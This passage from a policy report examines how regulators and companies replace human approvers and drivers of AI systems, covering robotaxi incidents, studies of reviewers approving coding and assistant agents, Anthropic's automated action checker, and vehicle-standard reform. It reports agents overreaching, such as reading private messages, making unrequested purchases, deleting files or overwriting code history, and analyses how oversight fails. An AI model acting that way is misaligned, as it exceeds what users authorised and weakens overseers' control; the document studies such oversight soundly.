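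The remote worker who helped to get the car out and the firefighters who marked off the road were each doing part of the absent driver's job. The remote worker's role was planned, and such roles are common. In a March 2026 letter to NHTSA, US senator Markey (2026) reported that companies rely on remote staff to guide cars through difficult situations, and that the companies' policies and the qualifications they require vary widely. Nobody had planned for the firefighters to direct traffic for a robotaxi while there was a fire to put out. If a regulator does not decide who should take over each part of the driver's job, it may fall to whoever is nearby.

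The recall form lists no breached safety standard because Zoox reported a defect, not a breach. NHTSA learned of the incident on 25 June through a report required under its exemption programme. Its general reporting order for automated vehicles covers crashes, but a car can stop in a firefighter's way without hitting anything. Regulators looking for duties that the rules don't list therefore need reports of near misses and obstructions as well as collisions. Carrier Management mentions several other examples, including robotaxis that drove around stopped school buses or froze on flooded roads.

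### The person who approves an agent's actions

The same questions apply to a person who approves what an AI agent does, although an approver often serves several purposes. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers and a clerk must approve each payment. The clerk may be there to catch errors, to confirm that the company has authorised the payment, to slow the agent down, to bear responsibility, or to give suppliers someone to appeal to. Software could take over some of these functions completely and others hardly at all.

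Part of catching errors is routine comparison. A program separate from the agent can match each invoice to a purchase order, reject duplicates and hold any payment to a bank account that the supplier has not used before. It can check every invoice equally thoroughly, but only for errors that someone thought to specify. A second AI model could look for anything else that seems odd, but if it resembles the agent's model, a forged email that deceives one may well deceive both. The case for keeping the clerk then depends on how often clerks catch what the software misses, which a company can measure.

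A human approval can make a payment valid as well as check that it is correct. Software can verify that the payee is on an approved list, that the amount is within a limit and that a manager's digital signature is genuine, but the authority to pay must originally come from someone entitled to spend the company's money. That person need not approve each payment. A manager could authorise up to €5,000 a month for named suppliers, much like the prior mandates that EU payment rules allow. The agent must have no means of changing the limit or using the manager's signature, because it could then approve its own payments.

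An approver also slows an agent down, often without anyone intending it. If an agent starts sending €200 to the wrong account every minute, the company loses €12,000 in an hour with no approval step. A clerk who approves only 20 payments an hour cuts that loss to €4,000, even without noticing anything wrong. Software can do this better, since a cap on payments per hour or a one-day hold takes none of the clerk's time. A hold helps only if somebody uses the time, such as a manager who gets an alert and can cancel the payment.

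Software can record who approved a payment and what information they had, but it cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can fine it, sue it or take away its licence. If software replaces the clerk, responsibility has to pass to another person or to a company. Zoox, for example, owns and operates its whole fleet, so it had to recall the fleet itself. This may be an improvement, because a clerk who has four seconds for each payment controls very little, and blaming the clerk gives the company less reason to allow more time.

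A company that removes the human who approves an agent's decisions may still need a human to review appeals. If the agent wrongly rejects a supplier's invoice, a clerk who confirmed the rejection and cannot be reached is no help to the supplier. Software could take the complaint, assemble the file and reverse obvious mistakes, but it could not supply the human intervention that the GDPR guarantees after certain automated decisions. Even where no law requires a human, someone with the authority to make an exception can deal with circumstances that the agent's instructions do not cover.

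The European and Californian clauses in the earlier inventory rely on people for different combinations of these functions. The laws do not use these labels, so the second column below is inferred from what each clause requires.

| Clause | What the person is mainly there for | What software could take over |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14, general duty | Catching errors | Spotting known anomalies and pausing the system, provided people can still oversee it |
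| AI Act, Article 14, biometric matches | Catching errors | Discarding weak matches before two people check the rest |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Catching errors; hearing appeals | Receiving a challenge and preparing the file |
| Payment Services Directive, strong authentication | Confirming authority | Checking that the amount and payee match what the customer approved |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Catching errors; bearing responsibility | Gathering records and pointing out missing evidence |
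| California privacy regulations | Catching errors; hearing appeals | Collecting the information that the reviewer must weigh |

Several of the six clauses slow an agent in practice because it has to wait for a person, but the table does not list this as a function. None of the clauses requires a waiting period, and the closest any comes to a speed limit is the cap on small payments that a bank may let through without a check. If lawmakers replaced the person with software, they could preserve every function in the table and the agent could still repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone noticed. To prevent that, they would have to write a delay or a cap into the rule.

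## Checking whether human approval of AI agents works

Developers and researchers have begun to measure how many of an agent's errors human approvers catch. Most of their evidence comes from programming, where agents are most common. A coding agent typically asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file.

### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in an engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of requests for approval, and it blamed "approval fatigue". In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Both articles promote a feature that hands most approvals to software, so the company had an interest in making manual approval look weak.

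An approval rate of 97% sounds damning, but it is compatible with perfect review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97%. So does a reviewer who refuses 30 harmless requests and lets every dangerous one through. If *d* is the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake, then:

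refusal rate = *dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*

The refusal rate alone cannot determine the three unknown numbers, but it does limit how many bad requests reviewers can have caught. If they refuse 3% of requests, they caught at most three bad ones in every hundred requests. If five in every hundred deserved refusal, they caught at most 60% of those. But Anthropic thinks most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case *d*, the share that deserves refusal, could be well below 3%.

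Claude Code users approve some kinds of requests more readily than others. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of them presumably want something different and have not found an error, but they are at least reading the plan.

The 97% also leaves out every action that didn't need approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. At some point, 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer.

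Claude Code users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

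That is a plausible reading, but an interruption shows only that somebody was paying attention at that moment. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input.

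In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7% of software practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully. One participant said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not tell the user enough to judge it. Some reports fell into both groups. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often review works, because people rarely report a deletion they prevented.

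### What reviewers catch

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch requires knowing where the errors are. Researchers had done this for simpler software long before agents became common, with discouraging results. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a 2022 review by Ben Green, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. Green worried more that a nominal human check makes faulty software look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

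Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when the human alone outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI alone outperformed the human. One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A reviewer with this bias will sometimes approve errors that an unaided person would not have made.

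Reviewing an agent's actions is harder than checking a single prediction, because the mistake may be in any of a long series of actions. For the largest of the recent trials, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew it only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

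The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than programmers are with their own systems. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what happens at work. The decline over a session is harder to explain this way, because the environment was just as artificial at the start.

People did much better in a trial reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In the trial, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions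 the task required.

Participants' decisions varied a lot with the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not the participant minded, so some of these approvals may have been sensible. Overreach also made up more than a third of the day's actions. A real reviewer might go for weeks without seeing any, and would have less reason to stay alert.

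Neither trial asked people to check finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks supplied with the task but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

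Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five, so asking reviewers how sure they are would have revealed little. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so no single catch rate applies even to the same people using the same agent.

Naturally occurring errors can be just as hard to spot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, even though the participants could follow each step and look at screenshots.

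### Too many requests, or too little thought

Approval can fail when a person receives more requests than they can consider. In Yan's trial, participants who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, 500 requests would take a little over an hour. If each request needed a minute's thought, all 500 would take more than eight hours, and the agent would spend most of the day waiting.

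*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two safeguards for the same coding agent, one that sends five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that sends 500. The paper argues that the second may not be safer, because routine requests use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one. Its results come from modelling, not from trials with people, but they are consistent with the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers.

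Organisations can avoid the problem by keeping tasks short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In Anthropic's data from other companies' software, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A rule that requires approval of each step is therefore hardest to follow on long, complex tasks, where the agent has the most opportunities to go wrong.

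Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Approval can also fail when reviewers have enough time but don't really consider the request. Results from two other groups in Yan's trial show that reducing the number of requests does not fix this. For one group, an AI model screened the 18 actions and sent ten to the participants for approval, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than those who had to review all 18 actions.

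The other group wrote its own rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information), participants told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They averaged about 11 requests each instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two times out of three. The group that was asked about every action approved overreaching ones only 40% of the time.

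The gap in approvals may have several causes, because Yan assigned some of the rule-writing group after random allocation had ended, and its members saw only the requests their rules sent them. Still, the group had fewer decisions to make and was less strict in making them. Its members felt about as much in control as everyone else.

Approval requests sometimes give the reviewer too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* mentions a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that some products show only "Allow this action?" with no context. Others display the raw command, which programmers can often judge but most other people cannot.

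The two failures need different remedies. Spending caps, grouped requests and sealed-off test environments reduce the number of decisions, but they do not make people think harder about the remaining ones. Requests that explain an action's effects may lead to better decisions, but they take longer to read. A company that adds explanations without reducing the number of requests may therefore only replace one failure with the other.

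### Supporting the reviewer or replacing the approval

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that review gets worse the longer people use agents, because using them erodes the skills that oversight requires. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared to take over when the machine fails. A programmer who stops writing code may slowly lose the ability to recognise bad code, and one who learns to program with an agent may never acquire it.

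They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals from users, including approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training can favour confident summaries that hide awkward details, which makes the next review harder.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human reviewers but change how they work. Reviewers might have to record an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not anchor them. Agents could group related actions for review, and software could handle checks that need no judgement. Employers could limit the length of shifts, keep reviewing separate from any role that benefits from approvals, and have staff regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice. The paper acknowledges that this kind of monitoring is workplace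 surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully.

The trials support the paper's claim that reviewers often miss errors, but its claim that agents erode skill has weaker support so far. For that claim, the paper draws on research into older automation, users' accounts, and studies of other tasks, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence shows whether a reviewer catches fewer of an agent's mistakes after a year than at the start.

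Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but in the researchers' trial, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at finding defects. The trial tested 36 participants once each, so it could easily have missed a gradual loss of skill. Researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months or years to settle the question.

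One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. This is a good explanation of why approving an agent's actions is difficult, but it does not show that people get worse at it.

Anthropic makes the best-documented case for replacing routine approval. It argues that most users don't review actions carefully, so a program that checks every action to the same standard is safer. In its "auto mode", which became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, a separate AI model allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three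 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

The Anthropic checker blocked 937, or 89%, of the same dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. It missed 116, and testers stopped only six of those, or about 5%. Adding a human check behind the automated one would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

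Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

In February, Anthropic warned that requiring people to approve every action an agent takes "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It recommended that lawmakers ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since an agent that never waits for its user gets more done. But Yan and Mitchell and colleagues, who do not sell agents, also doubt that repeated approval requests protect people.

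These comparisons are between the checker and people who review actions in a hurry. In the earlier engineering article, Anthropic tested a version of the checker on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and it missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic conceded that switching to the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

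The evidence therefore supports dropping approvals in which an ordinary user clicks through hundreds of technical requests. It is much less relevant to California's insurance law, which requires a doctor to decide whether to refuse treatment. That doctor is a specialist who considers one case at a time, and Anthropic's trial did not test that kind of review.

### When human review works

In the trial of silent defects, more skilled reviewers found more defects. Beginners found 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the trial included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. A rule that requires reviewers to know the subject, as California's does for doctors, therefore has better support than one that only requires training on the AI tool.

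Reviewers also need time. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. But successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, which would fit with stopping to read and think. An employer who judged reviewers by visible activity could reward the less successful reviewers.

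People seem to check more carefully just after a failure, but the effect is brief. Participants found 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. They also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of that gain, and the samples are small. Even so, telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort, and many approval systems never do it.

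What people are asked to approve also matters. A plan may be easier to judge than a string of commands, which might be why Claude Code's users reject so many more plans. However, Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers tend to assume the agent will follow its plan. Approving the plan is a safeguard only if something else, probably software, checks that the agent keeps to it.

A better display is not enough to make human approval reliable. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

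People can be useful even with a low catch rate if they notice different things from the machine, so a company that measures only how many errors they catch could miss their contribution. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a human worked with a team of AI agents. The human detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by one group of agents. But the agents mostly diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human looked at whether the results made physical sense.

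Success at one kind of review may not carry over to another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully also look closely at the actions it asks to take. It would be even riskier to assume that a result from programmers applies to a clerk looking at a forged invoice.

The share of errors that a reviewer catches depends on conditions such as the reviewer's skill, the number of requests, the information in each request and how rare the errors are, so the figure means little unless those conditions are reported. A regulator who wants to rely on human approval, or to abolish it, needs a figure measured under the conditions in which the rule will apply.

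## Choosing between design, performance and management requirements

A rule that requires a clerk to approve every payment an agent makes specifies a method but sets no target for how many bad payments the clerk must stop. The trials of human approval suggest that clerks can end up stopping only a few. A regulator who wants something better must decide what to require instead. Vehicle regulators face the same decision when they remove the requirement for a pedal or a mirror from a standard.

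A design requirement names the equipment or method to use, such as a foot control for the brakes. A performance requirement sets a measurable result and leaves the method open, such as stopping from 100 km/h within 70 metres. A management requirement obliges a firm to run a process for finding and controlling its own risks, and to show that the process works.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, link each kind of requirement to a stage of a firm's work. Management requirements apply while the firm is planning, design requirements (which they call technology-based) control what it does, and performance requirements control the results. Their examples of management requirements include the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rule for meat and poultry plants. Before then, inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria.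 The rule requires each plant to identify where contamination could occur, choose the points in the process where it can control the hazard, set a limit for each point, and plan what to do if a reading exceeds the limit. The plant chooses its own limits and methods.

Regulators often call rules like this "performance-based" because they leave firms so much freedom. The agency responsible for US pipelines used the label, but a study it later sponsored rejected it. That study, the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), argues that such rules govern how firms manage themselves and do not require them to have fewer accidents. It also describes a broader type of rule, the general duty, which requires an overall result without breaking it down into specific obligations. US employers, for instance, must keep their workplaces free from recognised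 hazards.

### What each kind costs

The table summarises the usual costs of the three kinds, based on both works.

| Requirement | To write | To meet | To enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The regulator must know a method that suits every firm | Simple, but a firm cannot switch to a better or cheaper method | An inspector checks that the equipment is there |
| Performance | The regulator must find a measure that tracks safety | A firm can use the cheapest method that passes | The cost depends on the test, which may be expensive or unreliable |
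| Management | The regulator needs only general criteria for a plan | A firm needs staff who can analyse risks, which is hardest for small firms | Inspectors must judge each plan and check that the firm follows it |

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice depends largely on how similar the firms are and how easily the regulator can measure results. If firms work similarly and their technology is stable, a design requirement that prescribes one method may suit them all. If the regulator can measure results cheaply, a performance requirement usually costs less overall because firms can look for better methods. Management requirements are most justified when firms differ and results are hard to measure.

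A plan protects people only if the firm carries it out. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but not to carry them out. The meat rule is stricter because inspectors can read a plant's records and take their own samples.

Offshore drilling shows why regulators turn to management requirements. Until 2010 the US government regulated drilling rigs mainly through detailed technical rules. In April of that year an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and released millions of barrels of oil. According to the Transportation Research Board, investigators criticised the rules for dealing with risks one by one and for encouraging companies to work through a checklist. Six months after the explosion, the government also required each operator to run a safety management system covering all its risks.

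It is hard to tell whether that change made drilling safer, because disasters are so rare that a few years without one prove little. The study also found a lack of systematic research on which type of rule works best under which conditions. Its lists of advantages and disadvantages therefore give a regulator a starting point but cannot settle the choice, as the study warns.

### Three requirements for one parking brake

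A single standard can mix these types, sometimes within a few lines. The current brake standard requires a parking brake of the "friction type", which works by pressing one surface against another. The brake must also stay engaged by mechanical means alone and hold the car still for five minutes on a 20% grade, facing uphill or downhill.

NHTSA's June 2026 proposal would delete the friction requirement. Sidley traces the requirement to an older standard, from when the parking brake also had to serve as an emergency brake. A modern car can instead lock its drivetrain, the parts that carry power from the motor to the wheels. The deletion would apply to all cars under the standard, including those with drivers, because the requirement is obsolete for them too.

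A standard revised to cover AI operators would keep the hill test. On a 20% grade, gravity pulls a two-tonne car downhill with a force of about 3,850 newtons, roughly a fifth of its weight. A tester can check whether the brake resists that force without knowing how the brake works or whether a person or a computer applied it.

NHTSA would also keep the requirement for mechanical retention, though it is a design requirement. As Crowell & Moring explain, a fully electric parking brake could release if the car lost power. A car may stay parked for weeks, and a five-minute test with a charged battery would not reveal this weakness. NHTSA could write a longer test with the power cut off, but requiring mechanical retention is simpler and rules out the known danger.

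The proposal adds a design requirement for cars without manual controls. Systems on board would have to activate the brakes, so a manufacturer could not rely solely on commands sent from outside the car. NHTSA is choosing the type of requirement clause by clause, and it does not always choose a performance requirement when there is no driver.

The types of requirement can also overlap. A US appeals court observed in 1988 that requiring a car to let its driver see in the dark is not very different from requiring lights. When only one known technology can meet a performance requirement, manufacturers have little choice, though they could still use a later invention.

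### Exempting, translating and deeming

After choosing what to require, a regulator still has to fit the change into existing text. The quickest way is to exempt the new machine. NHTSA prepared for this in its March 2022 rule on protecting occupants in crashes, which amended 13 standards and defined manually operated driving controls. Four years later, the agency could use that definition to propose adding one sentence each to the wiper and defroster standards, stating that vehicles without such controls "are excepted."

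Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* puts the 2022 rule's new regulatory text at more than 15,000 words, with the heaviest changes in the standard on seat belts, airbags and crash tests. A driverless car doesn't need a gear display, but somebody may still sit in the front left seat and need an airbag. NHTSA therefore had to restate which protection each seat needs, because it could not exempt driverless cars from crash protection.

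The definition makes exemptions easy to apply because anyone can see whether a car has a steering wheel, and NHTSA does not have to decide how capable the software is. But a car with poor software qualifies as easily as one with excellent software.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. As Sidley described it in March 2026, it would stop safety standards from requiring driverless cars to carry manual controls or equipment "intended only to support a human driver". NHTSA would not have to amend its standards one at a time, but somebody would still have to decide what each piece of equipment was for. The requirement for a brake warning light, for example, was written for the driver, yet NHTSA now thinks passengers need the light. Since US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, they would make many of those judgements first.

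Translating a requirement so that it no longer assumes a human driver takes longer but preserves more. The tyre placard's required location changes from the "driver's side" to the left side, and the placard still carries the same information. The brake proposal redefines the "service brake control", which is the pedal in an ordinary car. In a car without manual controls, it would be the part that turns the software's electronic command into braking force, such as a motor-driven rod, so every requirement that mentions the control would still refer to an actual part.

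A legislature can also keep the old requirement and declare that the new machine satisfies it. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined but the United States has not, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 bis, which took effect in July 2022, deems this requirement satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical regulations for the vehicle and the country's own law on how such vehicles may operate. This applies only within that country, so approval in Germany does not make the car lawful in France.

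This resembles NHTSA's 2016 decision to interpret "driver" to mean Google's software, but the treaty attaches conditions. The article helps only countries that have a law on operating automated vehicles, and where a country's rules are weak, a weak system can satisfy the treaty. The article also leaves each country to decide who takes over the driver's other duties, such as helping people after a crash.

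If lawmakers copied NHTSA's exemption and lifted a duty of human approval from any AI agent that has no approval screen, a company could escape the duty by removing the screen. Carmakers can similarly escape the wiper standard by removing the steering wheel, but then nobody in the car needs wipers to drive. A payment may still need checking even if the agent has no approval screen. It is safer to treat the duty as satisfied when the company meets stated conditions, because the company must then put something in the approver's place before removing the approver.

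### Regulating the driving itself

Changes to the rules on wipers and pedals do not specify how well the software must drive. In June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules addressed this in two documents with largely similar content. One is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with different legal systems, including the United States, can adapt.

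UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main obligations. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system throughout the life of the automated driving system. They must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Vehicles must record safety data, and manufacturers must monitor and report how the vehicles perform in service.

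The global technical regulation also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A manufacturer might claim that its robotaxi can carry passengers safely in one city at night. It would break that claim into smaller ones, such as the claim that the car detects pedestrians in dark clothing, and support each with test results. A reviewer can challenge a particular step, perhaps by pointing out that all the tests took place in dry weather.

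Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (session records in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This is close to what Coglianese and Lazer would predict, because manufacturers use different sensors and software, they update both often, and no single test measures safe driving. China's representative said that her country's regulation would build on the global text but add more detailed provisions.

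The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer writing it wants the product approved. The manufacturer may select evidence that helps its case, and it may also overlook a danger. The UN rules try to limit this with audits, standards for the credibility of simulations, and reports on vehicles in use. These checks depend on officials or auditors who understand the technology well enough to challenge the manufacturer.

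Britain also relies on official judgement. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British criminal law uses similar wording, judging dangerous driving against what is expected of a competent and careful driver. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Ministers authorise vehicles before they can operate as self-driving, so someone must decide whether a vehicle meets the standard.

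Even with a human benchmark, it is difficult to choose between judging an AI agent by its overall results and by its individual mistakes. A robotaxi might crash less often than careful drivers yet drive into a smoke-filled fire scene that almost any of them would avoid. The statute's phrase does not specify how many such mistakes are acceptable if the overall results are better.

### Why the American standard is harder to write

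In March 2026, NHTSA started work on its own performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to become one or more federal safety standards. The requirements must therefore use objective terms. NHTSA adds that the test procedures must also be objective and must let a manufacturer ensure that its vehicle complies.

A stopping test meets those conditions because a laboratory can repeat it. A laboratory can also repeat a simple traffic scene, such as a dummy pedestrian stepping out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. But good driving consists largely of coping with scenes that vary. A system could pass that test and fail when the pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, and a developer who knows the scene can tune the software to it. Secret or random scenes would make tuning harder, but they would also make it harder for a manufacturer to know before sale that its car complies,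 which it is legally expected to do.

NHTSA could try to measure results on the road instead. Serious crashes are too rare for this to work quickly. If a system drives *n* miles without a death, and human drivers have a death rate of *r* per mile, then the system has shown with 95% confidence that it is no worse than they are when:

*n* ≥ 3/*r*

American drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a self-driving system would need about 300 million miles without one to show that it is at least as safe. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take six years. The manufacturer would update the software many times in that period, and miles driven before an update might not count as evidence for the new version. Minor crashes provide data sooner, but a system that avoids them does not necessarily avoid fatal ones.

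Copying the UN approach would conflict with the US system, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Deciding whether a vehicle is "as safe as a competent driver" takes judgment, and no US official examines a safety case before a car goes on sale. The Safety Act also defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. A company's management system is not a vehicle or equipment, so it is doubtful that NHTSA could require one through a safety standard without a change in the law.

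The United States nevertheless voted for the global regulation. According to a January 2026 Federal Register notice, participating countries are expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of such a regulation, and to explain in writing if they find they cannot. NHTSA could perhaps turn parts of it into objective requirements, such as what data a vehicle must record, and leave the safety case to guidance or new legislation.

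NHTSA is also paying for research. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium with an arm of the engineering body SAE to gather data for the first standards. The announcement came after the brake proposal of June 2026, so the work should run until at least mid-2029. NHTSA's administrator hopes to have the first requirements before the administration ends in January 2029. To do that, the agency would have to write them before the research is complete.

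### Relaxing hardware rules first

The main criticism of NHTSA's programme is that it addresses hardware before driving behaviour. The agency has proposed to relax five hardware standards and plans to update others, including those on mirrors, lighting and stability control, but it has not yet proposed a standard for driving behaviour. The transport unions in TTD call the result piecemeal and want driving standards first.

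The brake proposal would ensure that a car can stop when the software commands it to. Sidley reports that, by NHTSA's own account, the proposal does not address whether the software brakes when traffic requires it. For human drivers, states partly address this by requiring a driving test, in which an examiner watches the applicant and uses judgement. There is no federal equivalent for software that drives a car.

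On the day it published the brake proposal, NHTSA withdrew a plan for a voluntary oversight programme called AV STEP. Under the plan, companies that reported on their operations and used independent assessors might have received exemptions from safety standards. Crowell & Moring report that carmakers thought the paperwork would outweigh the benefits, while the National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA concluded that too few companies would join. That is a fair reason to drop a voluntary programme, but AV STEP was the closest the agency had come to proposing a management requirement.

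NHTSA replies that it is developing driving requirements separately and will meanwhile rely on its power over safety defects, which covers dangers that no standard mentions. Zoox decided to recall its robotaxis 17 days after one drove into smoke, and follow-up on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

But the defect power works much like a general duty and has the same weaknesses. The regulator usually acts after something has gone wrong on the road. The Transportation Research Board warns that firms may underestimate penalties because they don't expect an accident, and that relying only on penalties after the fact may be unacceptable where the harm could be catastrophic. A developer also learns little in advance about how well its software must drive. NHTSA can call a failure to recognise smoke a defect once it has happened,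 but has no published measure of how much smoke a car should be able to recognise.

The critics are therefore right about the gap, but keeping the brake pedal would not fill it. The UN forum avoided much of the dispute by adopting the driving rules and, at the same session, amending about 90 existing regulations to work for automated vehicles, including those without a driver's controls. NHTSA could similarly tie its exemptions to a driving standard, but it would need to adopt one first.

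### One oversight duty in three forms

Lawmakers who regulate AI agents can choose among the same types of requirement. Suppose they want to stop an agent that pays a company's suppliers from making wrong payments. The numbers in these drafts are only illustrations.

| Form | Draft duty |
|---|---|
| Design | Before the agent pays more than €1,000, an employee must approve the payment on a screen that shows the payee, the amount and the invoice. |
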